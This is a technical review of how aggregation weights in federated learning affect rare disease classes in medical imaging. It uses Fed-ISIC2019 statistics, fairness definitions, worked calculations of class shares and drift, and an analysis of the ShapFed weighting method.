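# Weighted aggregation and rare disease classes in federated medical imaging

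## Federated learning, rare diagnoses and the meanings of fairness

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several organisations hold and cannot pool. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central computer merges the copies. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method with mobile phones in mind in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). It is also useful to hospitals, because privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe limit the movement of patient data between institutions. *Medical Imaging Applications of Federated Learning* (Sandhu, Taheri Gorji and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the medical interest to those limits. In imaging, the shared model is often a classifier that assigns an image, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, one diagnosis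 from a fixed list.

Some diagnoses on such a list are far rarer than others. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, count 3,720 photographs of moles from one Viennese camera system and 30 of dermatofibroma, a benign skin nodule. A shared model can recognise moles almost perfectly and score very well overall while missing every dermatofibroma. The standard way of merging the hospitals' copies of the model weights each hospital without regard to the diseases in its images, and researchers have proposed several other weightings to help the rare ones. Whether these help depends on which weighting they are compared with and how performance is measured, and papers differ on both.

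### One round of training

The hospitals are the clients and the central computer is the server. A round begins when the server sends the current model, a long list of numerical parameters $w_t$, to the clients. Each client then trains it on its own labelled images. It takes a small batch $b$, computes how the model's error $\ell$ on that batch changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a little way downhill:

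$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. After one or more passes through its images, client $k$ has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and sends that back. The images never leave the hospital. The server averages the versions it has received, and the next round starts from the average.

When the clients are phones, the server picks a random fraction of them each round. Hospital federations are much smaller, usually with 2 to 50 clients according to *FLamby*, a suite of medical benchmarks (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022). In the *FLamby* experiments, every client takes part in every round.

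With $K$ clients the average is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k = 1,$$

and $a_k$ is the aggregation weight of client $k$. McMahan and colleagues set $a_k = n_k/n$, where $n_k$ is the number of training images at client $k$ and $n$ the number in the whole federation. Their reason is simple. The average error over all the images equals the clients' own average errors weighted by $n_k/n$, so this choice makes every image count the same. If each client took only a single step, using all its images at once, the size-weighted average would be exactly the step that a computer holding the pooled data would take. With more local steps the match is no longer exact.

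The other common choice is $a_k = 1/K$, which gives every hospital the same weight. An image from a small hospital then counts for more than an image from a large one.

Both rules are called federated averaging, or FedAvg. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives them as alternatives within one formula. *Redefining Contributions* (Tastan, Fares and colleagues), which introduced the ShapFed weighting method, also describes FedAvg as using either rule, then writes it with a weight of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of participants. McMahan and colleagues use $n$ for the number of data points. "Better than FedAvg" can therefore mean better than either rule, and the difference matters when hospitals vary a lot in size.

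McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging parameters works, using pairs of small networks for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The averaged network was bad when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either original network. This is why every round begins with all clients receiving the same model.

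### How hospitals' images differ

Class imbalance means that some diagnoses have many more images than others. *A Survey on Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures it by dividing the size of the largest class by the size of the smallest, either within one client or over the whole federation. Label skew means that class proportions differ between clients. Either can occur without the other. If every hospital has 99 images of moles for each image of melanoma, the imbalance is severe but there is no label skew. Label skew is total if one hospital has only moles and another has only melanomas, but the classes are balanced across the federation if the two hospitals have the same number of images.

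Label coverage is the number of clients with at least one image of a class. It matters because "rare" can mean either that a disease has few images anywhere or that it has a fair number, but only at one or two hospitals.

Researchers studying these questions need data from several hospitals but often have only one dataset, so they usually divide it among clients with a Dirichlet split. The Dirichlet distribution generates random sets of shares that add up to one. For each diagnosis, the experimenter draws a share for every client and distributes the images accordingly (or draws a mix of diagnoses for each client, to similar effect). A parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the shares are. With six clients, the expected share is always 16.7%, but the standard deviation of the shares is about 29 percentage points at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.5 points at $\alpha = 100$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, one or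 two clients tend to end up with most of the images in a class.

A natural partition leaves the images with the institution or machine that produced them. Cyffers and colleagues argue that this is the safer test. In digital pathology, hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain, store and scan tissue, and shuffling the labels of a single collection reproduces hardly any of these differences. Some experiments combine natural and artificial partitions. *Federated Medical Image Classification under Class and Domain Imbalance* (2026) describes one that grouped skin images by three types of imaging device, then used a Dirichlet split to divide the groups among 56, 24 and 5 simulated clients, which preserved the real differences between devices.

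### Fed-ISIC2019

The most relevant natural partition here is Fed-ISIC2019, which Cyffers and colleagues built from the public training images of a 2019 skin-lesion competition. They kept the 23,247 images, out of 25,331, that had the metadata they needed. The dataset has eight diagnoses and six clients, or "centres", which come from only four institutions: the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Medical University of Vienna. Vienna counts as three centres because it used three imaging systems over the years.

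Some descriptions of the benchmark, including the one in *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025), list a ninth category for lesions that fit none of the other eight. That category belongs to the original competition's test set. The training data contain no examples of it, as *Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy* (2019) notes.

The training counts in the table below come from Cyffers and colleagues, and the weights follow from those counts. The class percentages come from *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (Leclercq, Bougleux and colleagues, 2026).

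| | Barcelona | Vienna, MoleMax | Vienna, DermLite | Queensland | New York | Vienna, Heine | Label coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 9,930 | 3,163 | 2,691 | 1,807 | 655 | 351 | |
| Weight by size | 53.4% | 17.0% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 3.5% | 1.9% | |
| Equal weight | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | |
| Melanoma | 22.6% | 0.6% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 16.5% | 6 |
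| Mole (nevus) | 34.0% | 94.1% | 54.6% | 35.9% | 53.3% | 78.6% | 6 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 22.7% | 0.1% | 6.5% | 12.3% | 0 | 1.4% | 5 |
| Actinic keratosis | 6.1% | 0 | 0.7% | 4.8% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Benign keratosis | 9.3% | 3.0% | 14.1% | 22.5% | 21.4% | 1.7% | 6 |
| Dermatofibroma | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0 | 1.1% | 5 |
| Vascular lesion | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0 | 0.6% | 5 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 3.3% | 0 | 0.4% | 8.0% | 0 | 0 | 3 |

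Tastan and colleagues list 2,961 training images for the third centre. This must be a typo for 2,691, the only figure that matches their stated total of 23,247.

Barcelona supplies more than half of every average under size weighting and a sixth under equal weights. With equal weights, an image in the small Heine archive counts about 28 times as much as one from Barcelona. Equal weights also favor Vienna, whose three archives together have half the weight instead of the third they have by size, purely because the department changed cameras.

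The data contain both kinds of rarity. Dermatofibroma has the fewest images in the parent competition's training set, 239 against 12,875 for moles (a ratio of about 1 to 54), yet five of the six centres have some. Squamous cell carcinoma has 628 images in that set, but only three centres have any, and one of those has very few. A remedy aimed at diseases that few hospitals have images of would treat these two quite differently.

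The skew has clinical causes, unlike skew generated by a Dirichlet split. Tschandl and colleagues explain that the MoleMax system serves a follow-up programme for high-risk patients, most with many moles. The Queensland practice is a primary care clinic whose patients have severe sun damage, which fits its large share of keratoses and carcinomas. The labels also have different origins, as a pathologist had confirmed the diagnosis for every Queensland image but for only 1.2% of the MoleMax images.

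Summary measures of skew can obscure the differences that matter for rare diseases. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing a client's class counts with the federation's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions match exactly. Common classes dominate this calculation, so on the percentages above New York scores about 0.95 despite having no images of five of the eight diagnoses.

### Keeping score

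The same thing happens with accuracy, the share of all test images that a model gets right. On a test set with 990 images of a common disease and 10 of a rare one, a model that labels everything as the common disease scores 99%.

Recall is the share of a class's images that the model correctly identifies, here 100% for the common disease and 0% for the rare one. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the recalls, or 50%. Random guessing would also achieve 50% with two classes, and 12.5% with the eight classes of Fed-ISIC2019. Cyffers and colleagues use balanced accuracy as the benchmark's official measure.

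Recall takes no account of false alarms in the class concerned. Precision does: it is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. The F1 score combines the two for class $c$,

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c},$$

where $TP_c$ counts the images correctly given label $c$, $FP_c$ the images wrongly given it, and $FN_c$ the images of class $c$ that the model missed. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over the classes.

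Suppose a second model finds 8 of the 10 rare cases but also raises 40 false alarms among the common ones. Its accuracy drops to 95.8%, so it is the worse model by that measure. Its balanced accuracy is 88.0%, and the false alarms lower that figure by only about two percentage points. Its macro-F1 is only 62.7%, because five out of six of its rare diagnoses are wrong. The model that finds no rare cases has a macro-F1 of 49.7%. Whether 40 false alarms are acceptable for 8 detections depends on the disease and on what happens to the patient next.

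Giving rare classes equal weight also makes the score unstable. The percentages from Leclercq and colleagues match the benchmark's training images, so subtracting those images from the full counts that Tschandl and colleagues give for the Heine archive leaves its test set of 74 moles, 9 melanomas, 4 benign keratoses and one vascular lesion. Recall is undefined for absent classes, so balanced accuracy averages only these four, and the single photograph of a vascular lesion decides a quarter of the centre's score. For one of the methods that Leclercq and colleagues tried, that score had a standard deviation of 14 points over five runs, which is unsurprising with so few images.

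The overall score also depends on how results are averaged across hospitals. In the same experiments, models trained with FedAvg and scored after each hospital's last local training had an average balanced accuracy of 69.4% when hospitals were weighted by size and 56.6% when they were weighted equally. New York's balanced accuracy was 23.6%, which the size-weighted average barely reflects.

### Four senses of fairness

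Concern for New York is a concern about fairness between hospitals, which is what the federated learning literature mostly means by "fairness". Huang and colleagues divide the subject into how well the model performs for different clients and how clients are rewarded for taking part. Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish fairness between clients from fairness between demographic groups. Neither scheme includes fairness between diseases, which tends to be discussed as class imbalance, so it is easy to cite a result about hospitals as if it were about diagnoses.

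Class fairness means that the shared model performs similarly across common and rare diseases, while client fairness means that it performs similarly across hospitals. Suppose three hospitals each test the model on 990 common and 10 rare images, and it classifies every common image correctly but misses every rare one. Each hospital measures 99% accuracy and 50% balanced accuracy, so client fairness is perfect even though class fairness is as poor as possible. Now suppose the model finds 90% of both diseases at two of the hospitals but only 60% of both at the third, which has an older camera. Across all the images it finds 80% of each disease, so class fairness is perfect, but the model performs much worse for patients at the third hospital.

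Collaborative fairness is the principle that clients who contribute more should receive better models. Tastan and colleagues measure it by the Pearson correlation, across clients, between each client's accuracy when training alone and the accuracy of its final model. If three hospitals reach 90%, 80% and 70% alone and 95%, 90% and 85% after federation, the correlation is 1, regardless of how accuracy on any rare disease has changed. If all three end at exactly the same accuracy, as strict client fairness requires, the correlation is undefined. Accuracy from training alone is also a questionable measure of contribution, because a small hospital with most of the federation's cases of a rare disease may train a poor model alone and still be the only one the others can learn that disease from.

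Which of these a federation should aim for depends on why its members differ. Carey and Wu imagine three hospitals in one network training a brain tumour classifier. If one hospital has poor scans because it gets less funding, the network may want equal performance everywhere. If that hospital chose to spend less on imaging, the network may prefer to reward the other two. In another case, each region sees only certain tumour types, and the network wants high overall accuracy on all of them, a goal Carey and Wu class as utilitarian. This case is the closest to the problem of rare diagnoses, but high overall accuracy does little to ensure that a model recognises rare tumours. A model that misses every case of a tumour type making up 1% of the scans loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

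Demographic group fairness requires something like equal error rates across groups of patients defined by, for example, sex, age or skin colour. It is also independent of the other kinds of fairness. If two thirds of the melanoma patients at every hospital are men, a model that detects 95% of melanomas in men and 80% in women will detect 90% at each hospital. If it also detects 90% of every other disease, it satisfies both class fairness and client fairness, but it misses four times as large a share of melanomas in women as in men.

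## How averaging loses a rare disease, and what weights can change

An aggregation weight applies to a hospital's whole model, so the server cannot use it to emphasise one disease alone. Its effect on a disease depends on how common that disease is at that hospital compared with the other hospitals. A short calculation gives the size of this effect and the limits that no choice of weights can overcome.

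### The effective class share

Let $\pi_k(c)$ be the fraction of client $k$'s images that belong to class $c$. The client's average error $F_k$ is a mixture of its average errors on the separate classes, $F_k(w) = \sum_c \pi_k(c) F_{k,c}(w)$. Averaging over the clients with aggregation weights $a_k$, and collecting the terms for each class, gives

$$F(w) = \sum_k a_k F_k(w) = \sum_c s_c\, \bar F_c(w), \qquad s_c = \sum_k a_k\, \pi_k(c),$$

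where $\bar F_c$ is a weighted average of the clients' errors on class $c$. The number $s_c$ is the effective class share, the fraction of the training objective that falls on the class. Nair, Jagadeesh and Datta (2026), in *Fast Convergence through Distributed Augmentation for Class-Imbalanced Federated Learning*, derive this for weights by size, where $s_c$ is simply the class's fraction of all the images. The same algebra works for any weights.

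Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 images, of which 40 (0.5%), 15 (1%) and 100 (20%) show a rare disease. Weighting the hospitals by size gives the disease a share of 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.55%, while weighting them equally raises it to 7.2%.

The share matters because a classifier that minimises the objective uses it as the prior probability of the disease. With only one other class, a share of 1.55% means an image's appearance must be about 64 times as frequent in the rare disease as in the common one for the model to predict the rare label. At 7.2%, the factor is 13. Many real cases are ambiguous enough to fall between those two thresholds.

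If every client has the same class mix, $\pi_k(c)$ is the same for all $k$, and because the weights sum to one, changing them does not change the share $s_c$. When the mixes differ, $s_c$ is a weighted average of the clients' own fractions, so it can never exceed the largest of them. In the example, the maximum is 20%, which the server can reach only by giving hospitals A and B zero weight.

The class percentages of Fed-ISIC2019 show how much these limits bite on real data:

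| | Share, weights by size | Share, equal weights | Highest possible share | Centre that sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole (nevus) | 48.9% | 58.4% | 94.1% | Vienna, MoleMax |
| Actinic keratosis | 3.8% | 1.9% | 6.1% | Barcelona |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% | Queensland |
| Vascular lesion | 1.1% | 0.9% | 2.4% | Vienna, DermLite |
| Dermatofibroma | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.5% | Vienna, DermLite |

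Equal weights helped a lot in the invented example, but here they lower the share of all four uncommon diagnoses and raise the share of moles. The small centres that gain weight, New York and the Heine archive, have few of the rare lesions. Equal weighting helps a rare disease only if the small hospitals are the ones that see it.

### What unequal weights cost

Weighting by size is a choice about which patients the model is for. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, describe federated training as learning from a mixture of the clients' populations, and argue that the mixture given by sample sizes may be quite unlike the one the model will meet in use. But departing from it has a statistical price. If the errors on individual images vary independently and by similar amounts, a weighted average of them is as noisy as a plain average over

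$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k a_k^2 / n_k}$$

images. This effective sample size equals the full $n$ when weights are proportional to size, and is smaller for all other weights. For the three hospitals:

| Weights of A, B and C | Share of the rare disease | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| By size: 80%, 15%, 5% | 1.55% | 10,000 |
| Equal: 33.3% each | 7.2% | about 3,200 |
| Half to C, the rest by size: 42.1%, 7.9%, 50% | 10.3% | 1,900 |
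| All to C: 0, 0, 100% | 20% | 500 |

Mohri and colleagues call the ratio $n/n_{\text{eff}}$ the skewness of the weights. It appears under a square root in their upper bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Moving from size weights to equal weights in the example makes that term about 1.8 times as large. The bound allows for unlucky training samples, so the actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller.

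Most of the harm from equal weights comes from images nobody meant to emphasise. Each image from hospital C counts 16 times as much as one from hospital A, and four fifths of C's images, 400 in total, show the common disease. These images make up more than a quarter of the objective, up from 4%.

The federation also gains no rare images. It still has 155, and because they now count unequally, the same calculation within the class gives an effective number of about 113. Hospital C's share of the weight on the disease rises from 65% to 93%, so the shared model learns mainly how the disease looks in C's patients and through C's cameras.

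Giving the rare disease more weight also increases false alarms. If the disease looks the same at every hospital, a model trained at a disease share of 7.2% will overestimate the odds of disease about 15-fold at hospital A, where the share is 0.5%. With weights by size, the overestimate is about threefold. Wicaksana, Yan and Cheng (2024), in *Non-parametric Regularization for Class Imbalance Federated Medical Image Classification*, warn that forcing a federated model towards a balanced class distribution can make it perform worse for some clients than the models they trained alone.

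On Fed-ISIC2019, equal weights reduce the effective sample size from 18,597 to about 6,300. For the rare diagnoses, the resulting change in shares does not justify this reduction.

### More than one local step

The weights determine the objective, but training may not minimise it. If each client takes one full local step, the average moves exactly one step down the weighted objective, as it does with weights by size. This no longer holds when clients take more steps, because each client computes the later ones from its own altered model.

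Even in a model with a single parameter $x$, the number of local steps changes where federated averaging settles. Suppose one client's error is $\tfrac12 x^2$, lowest at 0, and another's is $2(x-1)^2$, lowest at 1. With equal weights, their average error is lowest at $x = 0.8$. With a step size of 0.1 and one local step per round, federated averaging settles at 0.8. With ten local steps it settles at about 0.60, and if each client trains to completion every round, at 0.5. The second client's error curve is steeper, so its early steps are larger, but they shrink as it approaches its own minimum, and its extra influence fades.

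Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculates how large this displacement can be for bowl-shaped (quadratic) errors. It is zero with one local step and can reach $\zeta (L-\mu)/(2\mu L)$ with complete local training, where $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvatures and $\zeta$ measures how strongly the clients disagree at the true optimum. In the paper's example, $\mu = 1$, $L = 4$ and $\zeta = 0.8$ give a worst-case displacement of 0.3. The formula gives no figure for neural networks, whose error surfaces are far less regular.

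For less restricted models, Nair and colleagues bound how slowly federated averaging converges. One term in their bound grows with the differences between the clients' class mixes and is multiplied by $(E-1)^2$, where $E$ is the number of local steps, so it also vanishes when $E = 1$.

In practice, hospitals usually make the same number of passes through their data, and a pass takes more steps at a large hospital. With batches of 50 images, one pass takes 160 steps at hospital A, 30 at B and 10 at C. While the steps are small, a client's model moves roughly in proportion to the number of steps it takes, so the client's influence is closer to its weight times its number of steps. Under equal weights, this brings the rare disease's share back to 1.55%, the figure for weighting by size when the difference in steps is ignored. Under weighting by size, the share falls to about 0.6%.

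*Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that the shared model converges to the wrong objective when clients take unequal numbers of local steps, and proposed normalising their updates to prevent this. Many later experiments do not normalise them. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) limits local training to one pass to reduce drift, but its batches of 128 on Fed-ISIC2019 still imply about 78 steps a round for Barcelona and 3 for the Heine archive. Anyone comparing aggregation weights therefore needs to know how many steps each client took.

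### Hospitals that never see the disease

Drift is especially damaging to a class that is absent from a client, for reasons that lie in the last layer of the classifier. The earlier layers turn image $i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$, its features. The last layer has a vector $v_c$ for each class and gives the class a score $v_c \cdot h_i$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

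$$p_{i,c} = \frac{e^{v_c \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j \cdot h_i}}.$$

Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, split the training step for $v_c$ into two parts, where $y_i$ is the correct label:

$$v_c \leftarrow v_c + \eta \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (1-p_{i,c})\, h_i \;-\; \eta \sum_{i:\, y_i \neq c} p_{i,c}\, h_i .$$

Training on an image of the class moves the class's vector towards that image's features, while training on any other image moves the vector away from that image's features. If a hospital has no images of the class, its training only moves the vector away. In many networks the features are never negative, so each of these updates lowers the class's score on practically any image, including images of the disease itself.

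Images without the disease also make a model less likely to predict it when a single computer trains on pooled data, but the rare images regularly counteract that effect. In federated training, a hospital without the disease can train its model for hundreds of steps before the server next averages the models.

Suppose only hospital C has the disease, and local training there raises the disease's score on a typical case by $u$, while training at A and B lowers it by $d$. If the features stay fixed, averaging changes the score by $a_C u - (1-a_C)d$. For the score to rise, $u$ must be more than 19 times $d$ with weights by size, but only more than twice $d$ with equal weights.

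A hospital with a few cases can still have this problem. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration*, the 2022 paper that introduced FedLC, derives a ratio of common to rare images beyond which local training tends to lower the rare class's score on its own images. For example, suppose the model at the original three hospitals gives the rare disease a probability of 20% on true cases and 2% on other images, all feature vectors have length 1, and those of the two classes have an inner product of 0.5. Each rare image then raises the score of a typical case by $0.8\eta$, and each common image lowers it by $0.02 \times 0.5\,\eta = 0.01\eta$. These effects cancel at 80 common images per rare one.

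Hospital A has 199 negatives per case and hospital B has 99, so the first local step lowers the score at both, even though they have 55 cases between them. Hospital C has 4 negatives per case, and the score there rises steeply. The pooled data have about 64, so the size-weighted average still rises slightly after one step. With equal weights the rise is about 19 times as large. This is much more than the increase in hospital C's share of the weight would suggest, because under size weights the decreases at A and B almost cancel the increase at C.

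Experiments on everyday images support the algebra. Li and colleagues trained a network on eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. After one pass through the data, the vectors of the two missing classes had become almost identical, so the last layer could no longer separate those classes. The FedLC paper measured five clients' accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 400 rounds, before and after local training. Accuracy rose on each client's common classes, fell sharply on its rare ones and dropped to almost zero on the absent ones.

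These are measurements of local models, and averaging repairs only some of the damage. In a demonstration with two clients, one holding the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9, Li and colleagues found that the averaged class vectors matched the images poorly. In *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024) divided CIFAR-10 among clients by Dirichlet splits. The shared model's accuracy under FedAvg fell from 91.5% to 62.9% as the Dirichlet parameter fell from 0.5 to 0.05. No class in CIFAR-10 is rare overall, so the uneven division alone caused the drop.

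The push on the last layer cannot be the whole explanation, though. Guo and colleagues also tried a calibrated loss that removes absent classes from the softmax calculation, which eliminates the push, but accuracy on those classes still collapsed during local training. They attribute this to lost information, since nothing in such a loss preserves what the shared model had learned about diseases missing from a client's data.

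### Few images or few hospitals

Bajpai, Saxena and colleagues (2026) designed the weighting in *FedRAW* to address low label coverage, where few clients have a given class. They found that the problem gets worse when those clients are also slow to send updates. Aggregation weights have a very different effect on a class with few images in total.

Nair and colleagues divided images from eight CIFAR-10 classes among eight clients in two ways, keeping the class totals the same. The largest class had 4,904 images and the smallest had 20. In the first division, all the clients had nearly the same mix of classes (one published count of 5,800 must be a misprint for 580, the only figure that fits the total). In the second, most classes were concentrated at one or two clients. With plain FedAvg, overall accuracy was 53.5% in the first division and 21.8% in the second, while the F1 score of the smallest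 class was 0.008 and 0.001. The uneven division greatly reduced overall accuracy, but the smallest class's F1 score was already close to zero when the clients had similar data.

*Federated Model Aggregation via Self-Supervised Priors for Highly Imbalanced Medical Image Classification* (Elbatel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for gastrointestinal images. FedAvg scored 94% on common classes and 3% on rare ones when every client had a similar class mix. Aggregation weights cannot change the class shares in such a federation.

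Raising the share may not be enough either. When Nair and colleagues used a loss that weighted errors on rare classes more heavily, the F1 score of the smallest class stayed below 0.01 in both divisions. Twenty images may be too few to learn from, whatever their weight.

A third division again concentrated the classes, but even the smallest class had 3,671 images, and its F1 score under FedAvg was 0.90. The comparison is rough because the smallest class was a different one this time and may have been easier to recognise. Still, the result suggests that a model trained with FedAvg can recognise a class concentrated at one client if that client has thousands of examples and a substantial weight.

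In the second division, the smallest class makes up 0.3% of all the images. Equal client weights would raise its share to 2.6%, but they would cut the effective sample size from 6,816 to about 360 because some clients have hardly any data. No weighting could raise the share above 10%, which would require putting all the weight on a client with ten images, one of which belongs to the class. Label coverage, as usually defined, is perfect for this class because every client has at least one example, but this measure counts a hospital with a single case the same as a specialist centre.

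Aggregation weights can help with a rare disease only if the disease is much more common at some hospital than elsewhere and that hospital has enough images to learn from. Low coverage makes such a hospital more likely but does not guarantee one. If a disease occurs at only one hospital and makes up 0.5% of that hospital's images, no choice of weights can raise the disease's share above 0.5%.

In Fed-ISIC2019, squamous cell carcinoma meets the condition, but dermatofibroma does not, because no weights can raise its share above 1.5%. Giving Queensland half of the total weight and dividing the rest among the other hospitals by size would nearly double the carcinoma's share, from 2.6% to 5.0%, with an effective sample size of about 6,500. The same change would cut the share of vascular lesions from 1.1% to 0.7%, because Queensland has very few of them, so raising one rare disease's share can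 lower another's.

Some weighting rules can reduce the influence of clients with many rare disease cases. *Aggregation Weighting of Federated Learning via Generalization Bound Estimation* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives less weight to clients whose data differ strongly from the rest. This is a reasonable defence against noisy data, but it would tend to reduce hospital C's weight because its data are unusual, which is also why they are useful. *Multi-Level Analyzation of Imbalance to Resolve Non-IID-Ness in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes giving more weight to clients with less skewed data. Hospital C might benefit from that rule because its 20:80 mix is the most even of the three, but a referral centre with almost only rare disease cases would lose influence.

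## ShapFed: scoring each hospital's contribution to each class

ShapFed bases each hospital's aggregation weight on how much its model seems to help the shared model on each class. This looks useful for rare diseases, because a hospital could gain weight for a diagnosis that only it can train the shared model to make. Tastan and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, built it on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group. The weights come from a much simpler calculation, which merges each hospital's class scores into one number before the server averages the models.

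### The Shapley value

Let $\nu(S)$ measure how good a model is when only the hospitals in group $S$ train it. Imagine the $n$ hospitals joining the federation one at a time. The Shapley value of hospital $i$ is the amount by which its arrival raises $\nu$, averaged over all possible joining orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\bigr),$$

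where $N$ is the set of all hospitals and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. A hospital that never adds anything gets zero, and two hospitals that always add the same amount get the same value. These properties are why many researchers regard it as a fair way to divide credit.

The credit a rare-disease hospital receives depends on the choice of $\nu$. Suppose hospitals P and Q have images only of a common disease that makes up 99% of the test set, and hospital R has images only of a rare disease that makes up the other 1%. Assume that a group recognises a disease perfectly if any member has images of it, and never otherwise. P and Q then split the credit for the common disease equally, because whichever joins first gets all of it and each is equally likely to be first. If $\nu$ is overall accuracy, the Shapley values of P, Q and R are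 49.5, 49.5 and 1 percentage points. If $\nu$ is balanced accuracy, they are 25, 25 and 50.

The exact calculation needs $\nu$ for each of the $2^n - 1$ possible groups of clients. That is 63 groups for the six centres of Fed-ISIC2019, about a million for 20 hospitals and about $10^{15}$ for 50. Strictly, each group should train its own model from scratch. A faster version averages the models that each group's clients have already sent and tests that average.

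With six hospitals, running 63 tests per round would be feasible. Getting labelled test images for the server is harder, because hospitals cannot send theirs and a public collection may not resemble their patients. In larger federations, computing time is also a problem. Xu, Lyu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, timed a Shapley method that uses validation accuracy and samples joining orders instead of trying them all. With ten clients and a small digit-recognition task, scoring the clients took 141 times as long as training the model.

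### Replacing accuracy with direction

Xu and colleagues use the direction of each client's update instead of test images. An update is the list of changes that local training makes to the parameters. The server scales all the updates to the same length and takes a weighted sum. A group's value is the cosine between its combined update and that of the whole federation. The cosine is 1 for updates that point in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates that point in opposite directions.

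Shapley values for this $\nu$ still require every group, so the method, called the cosine gradient Shapley value (CGSV), uses a shortcut. It scores each client by the cosine between its own update $u_i$ and the total $u_N$:

$$\phi_i \approx \psi_i = \cos(u_i, u_N).$$

The Shapley value is meant to compare the federation with and without a client, but the shortcut never makes this comparison. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but it holds only if no client's update is too close to perpendicular to the total. They consider an update that violates this condition to be of poor quality.

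This reading makes sense when the problem is bad data. In one ShapFed test, five clients had 600 handwritten digits each, and three of them had 20%, 40% and 60% of their labels wrong. Those three had average scores of 0.194, 0.088 and 0.043, against about 0.33 and 0.34 for the two clean clients. But an update can also be at right angles to the total because the client's data adds something to the model that no other client's data does.

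Xu and colleagues also tested clients that had between one and ten of the ten digits, and expected those with fewer digits to do worse. Marking down the one-digit client does little harm in that setting, because the ten-digit client has the same digit. But when one hospital has the federation's only cases of a disease, no other hospital can supply them.

### From class scores to weights

ShapFed applies the cosine shortcut to the last layer only, one class at a time. As the previous section described, this layer has a vector for each diagnosis. The server takes client $k$'s vector for class $c$, $\hat w_{k,c}$, and the corresponding vector of the averaged model, $\hat w_{s,c}$, and computes the class-specific contribution

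$$\Gamma_{k,c} = \cos(\hat w_{k,c}, \hat w_{s,c}).$$

It then rescales each cosine to lie between 0 and 1, averages over the $M$ classes and divides by the total so that the weights sum to one:

$$\gamma_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} \frac{1+\Gamma_{k,c}}{2}, \qquad a_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\sum_j \gamma_j}.$$

All clients start with equal weights, and the server smooths the cosines over successive rounds. ShapFed-WA is the version that changes only the aggregation weights.

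Tastan and colleagues describe the vectors both as parameters and as gradients. The choice matters because clients that start a round from the same model end it with similar parameters, though their updates can differ much more. Cosines between the parameters would therefore all be close to 1, and the weights almost equal.

Even then, the rescaling compresses the differences. If two hospitals have mean cosines of 0.8 and 0.2, the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.6. The weights are then 60% and 40%, so a fourfold difference in mean cosine becomes a 1.5-fold difference in weight. If no hospital's mean cosine is negative, every $\gamma_k$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and no hospital can have more than twice the weight of another. With six hospitals, every weight then lies between 9.1% and 28.6%.

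Weights within these limits can do little to help rare diseases on Fed-ISIC2019. The class percentages of Leclercq and colleagues imply that the best allowed weights would give squamous cell carcinoma an effective share of 2.9%, compared with 2.0% under equal weights and 2.6% under weights by size. Dermatofibroma could reach 1.0%, compared with 0.9% under equal weights. If ShapFed-WA substantially improves recognition of either disease, the change in class shares can hardly be the reason.

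Averaging over classes removes most of the method's apparent advantage. In a task with eight diagnoses, a specialist hospital with a cosine of 0.9 for a rare disease and 0.3 for each of the other seven has a $\gamma_k$ of about 0.69. A general hospital with a cosine of 0.1 for the rare disease and 0.6 for each of the others gets 0.77. The server therefore gives the general hospital more weight, and that weight applies to its whole model, including the vector for the rare disease, where its cosine is lowest. Raising the cosine for a single disease from 0 to 1 adds only 0.0625 to $\gamma_k$.

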